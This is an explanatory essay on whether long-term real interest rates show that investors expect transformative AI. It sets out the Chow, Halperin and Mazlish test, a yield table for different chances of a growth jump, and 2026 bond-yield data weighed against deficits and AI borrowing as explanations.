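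Forecasters who predict low economic growth may still expect AI to achieve a lot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a newer round of forecasts, in which experts predicted 500,000 deaths a year from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with 1.65 million if it is slow. Saving those lives would add little to American GDP.

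### The interest-rate test

Investors have more to lose from a bad forecast than survey respondents do, so their behaviour may be better evidence of what they believe. In *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) proposed looking at long-term real interest rates (rates minus inflation). If people expect to be much richer in 20 years, they have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, which pushes real rates up. The fear that AI will kill everyone has the same effect, because people have less reason to save for a future that may not come.

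A standard formula for the real interest rate is

r ≈ ρ + η × g + d

where ρ measures impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, and d is the yearly chance of extinction. The number η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1 percent, η is 1 and nobody expects extinction, 2 percent growth implies a real rate of 3 percent, and 18 percent growth implies 19 percent.

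Long-term real rates were far below that level in early 2023. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating it. They developed the argument further in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

The test is much better at detecting confidence in transformative AI than at detecting a modest chance of it. Suppose that investors see some chance of growth jumping from 2 to 20 percent in ten years' time and staying there. The standard theory, with the same ρ and η, gives these real yields on a 30-year bond:

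| Chance of the jump | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 5.2% |
| 100% | 15% |

A 10 percent chance of faster growth hardly changes the yield because a bond is still valuable if growth stays slow, and investors value money most in futures where they are poorer. A 10 percent chance of extinction within 30 years would raise the yield by a similar amount, so the test can't distinguish expectations of faster growth from fears of extinction.

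The link between growth and interest rates is also uncertain. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that it depends on the kind of growth. If AI only gives people more of what they already buy, an extra dollar will matter less to them later. If it brings new things worth paying for, such as treatments that keep people young, they may want to save more now, which would lower interest rates. People unsure about their future income may also save more as a precaution.

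In Maresca's (2025) model, from *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, people who expect AI's benefits to go mainly to those who already own wealth compete to accumulate it beforehand. This competition can push interest rates up well before any breakthrough, while the return on productive capital falls behind. A high interest rate would then partly reflect the competition for wealth, so investors could not infer expected growth directly from it.

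Even economists who model fast growth sometimes leave out the link between expected growth and the return to capital. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 percent, but the net return to capital rises only from 6.5 to 8.3 percent. They acknowledge that their model omits this link and that including it could raise the return substantially.

### What interest rates show in 2026

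Real rates have risen considerably since Chow and colleagues wrote their essay. Reuters' *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* put the US 30-year real yield at around 3 percent in August 2026, close to an 18-year high. In September, the US government sold ten-year inflation-protected bonds at a real yield of 2.65 percent, the highest since 2008, according to 金融界's *美国10年期TIPS中标实际收益率创2008年以来新高，政府及企业借贷规模快速扩张引关注* (2026). Ten-year yields had risen 0.48 percentage points since the start of the year, and 0.41 points of that came from real yields, so higher expected inflation explains little of the increase.

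AI is only one possible cause of rising yields. In *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, Brooks (2026) compares American saving with investment and concludes that the government's budget deficit is overwhelmingly to blame. The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026) reports that strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through expectations of growth. AI companies are also borrowing heavily to build data centres, which can raise interest rates even if their lenders expect ordinary growth.

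News about AI has not moved interest rates as the test would predict. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* tracks the real interest rate that investors expect for the five years starting five years from now. This rate rose by about one percentage point between January 2023 and PIMCO's analysis. But long-term yields tended to fall around the 43 days on which leading companies released important new models. Investors may have expected even better models, or the releases may have made them more uncertain and so more eager to save. Either way, the yield movements around release days don't support the idea that AI progress caused the rise.

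Past optimism about technology has pushed rates higher than this. During the internet boom, the real yield on ten-year US bonds reached 4.41 percent in January 2000 (Advisor Perspectives, *3% Real TIPS Yields*, 2026), but transformative growth did not follow.

The earlier example gives a rough idea of what investors might believe. If AI explained all of a one-point rise in the 30-year real yield, investors would see about a one-in-four chance of growth jumping to 20 percent ten years from now. If AI explained only a fifth of the rise, in line with ING's estimate, the implied chance would be about 6 percent. Both figures depend heavily on the assumed size and date of the jump. But if most investors were confident that growth would reach 20 percent in the 2030s, long-term real rates should be far above 3 percent.
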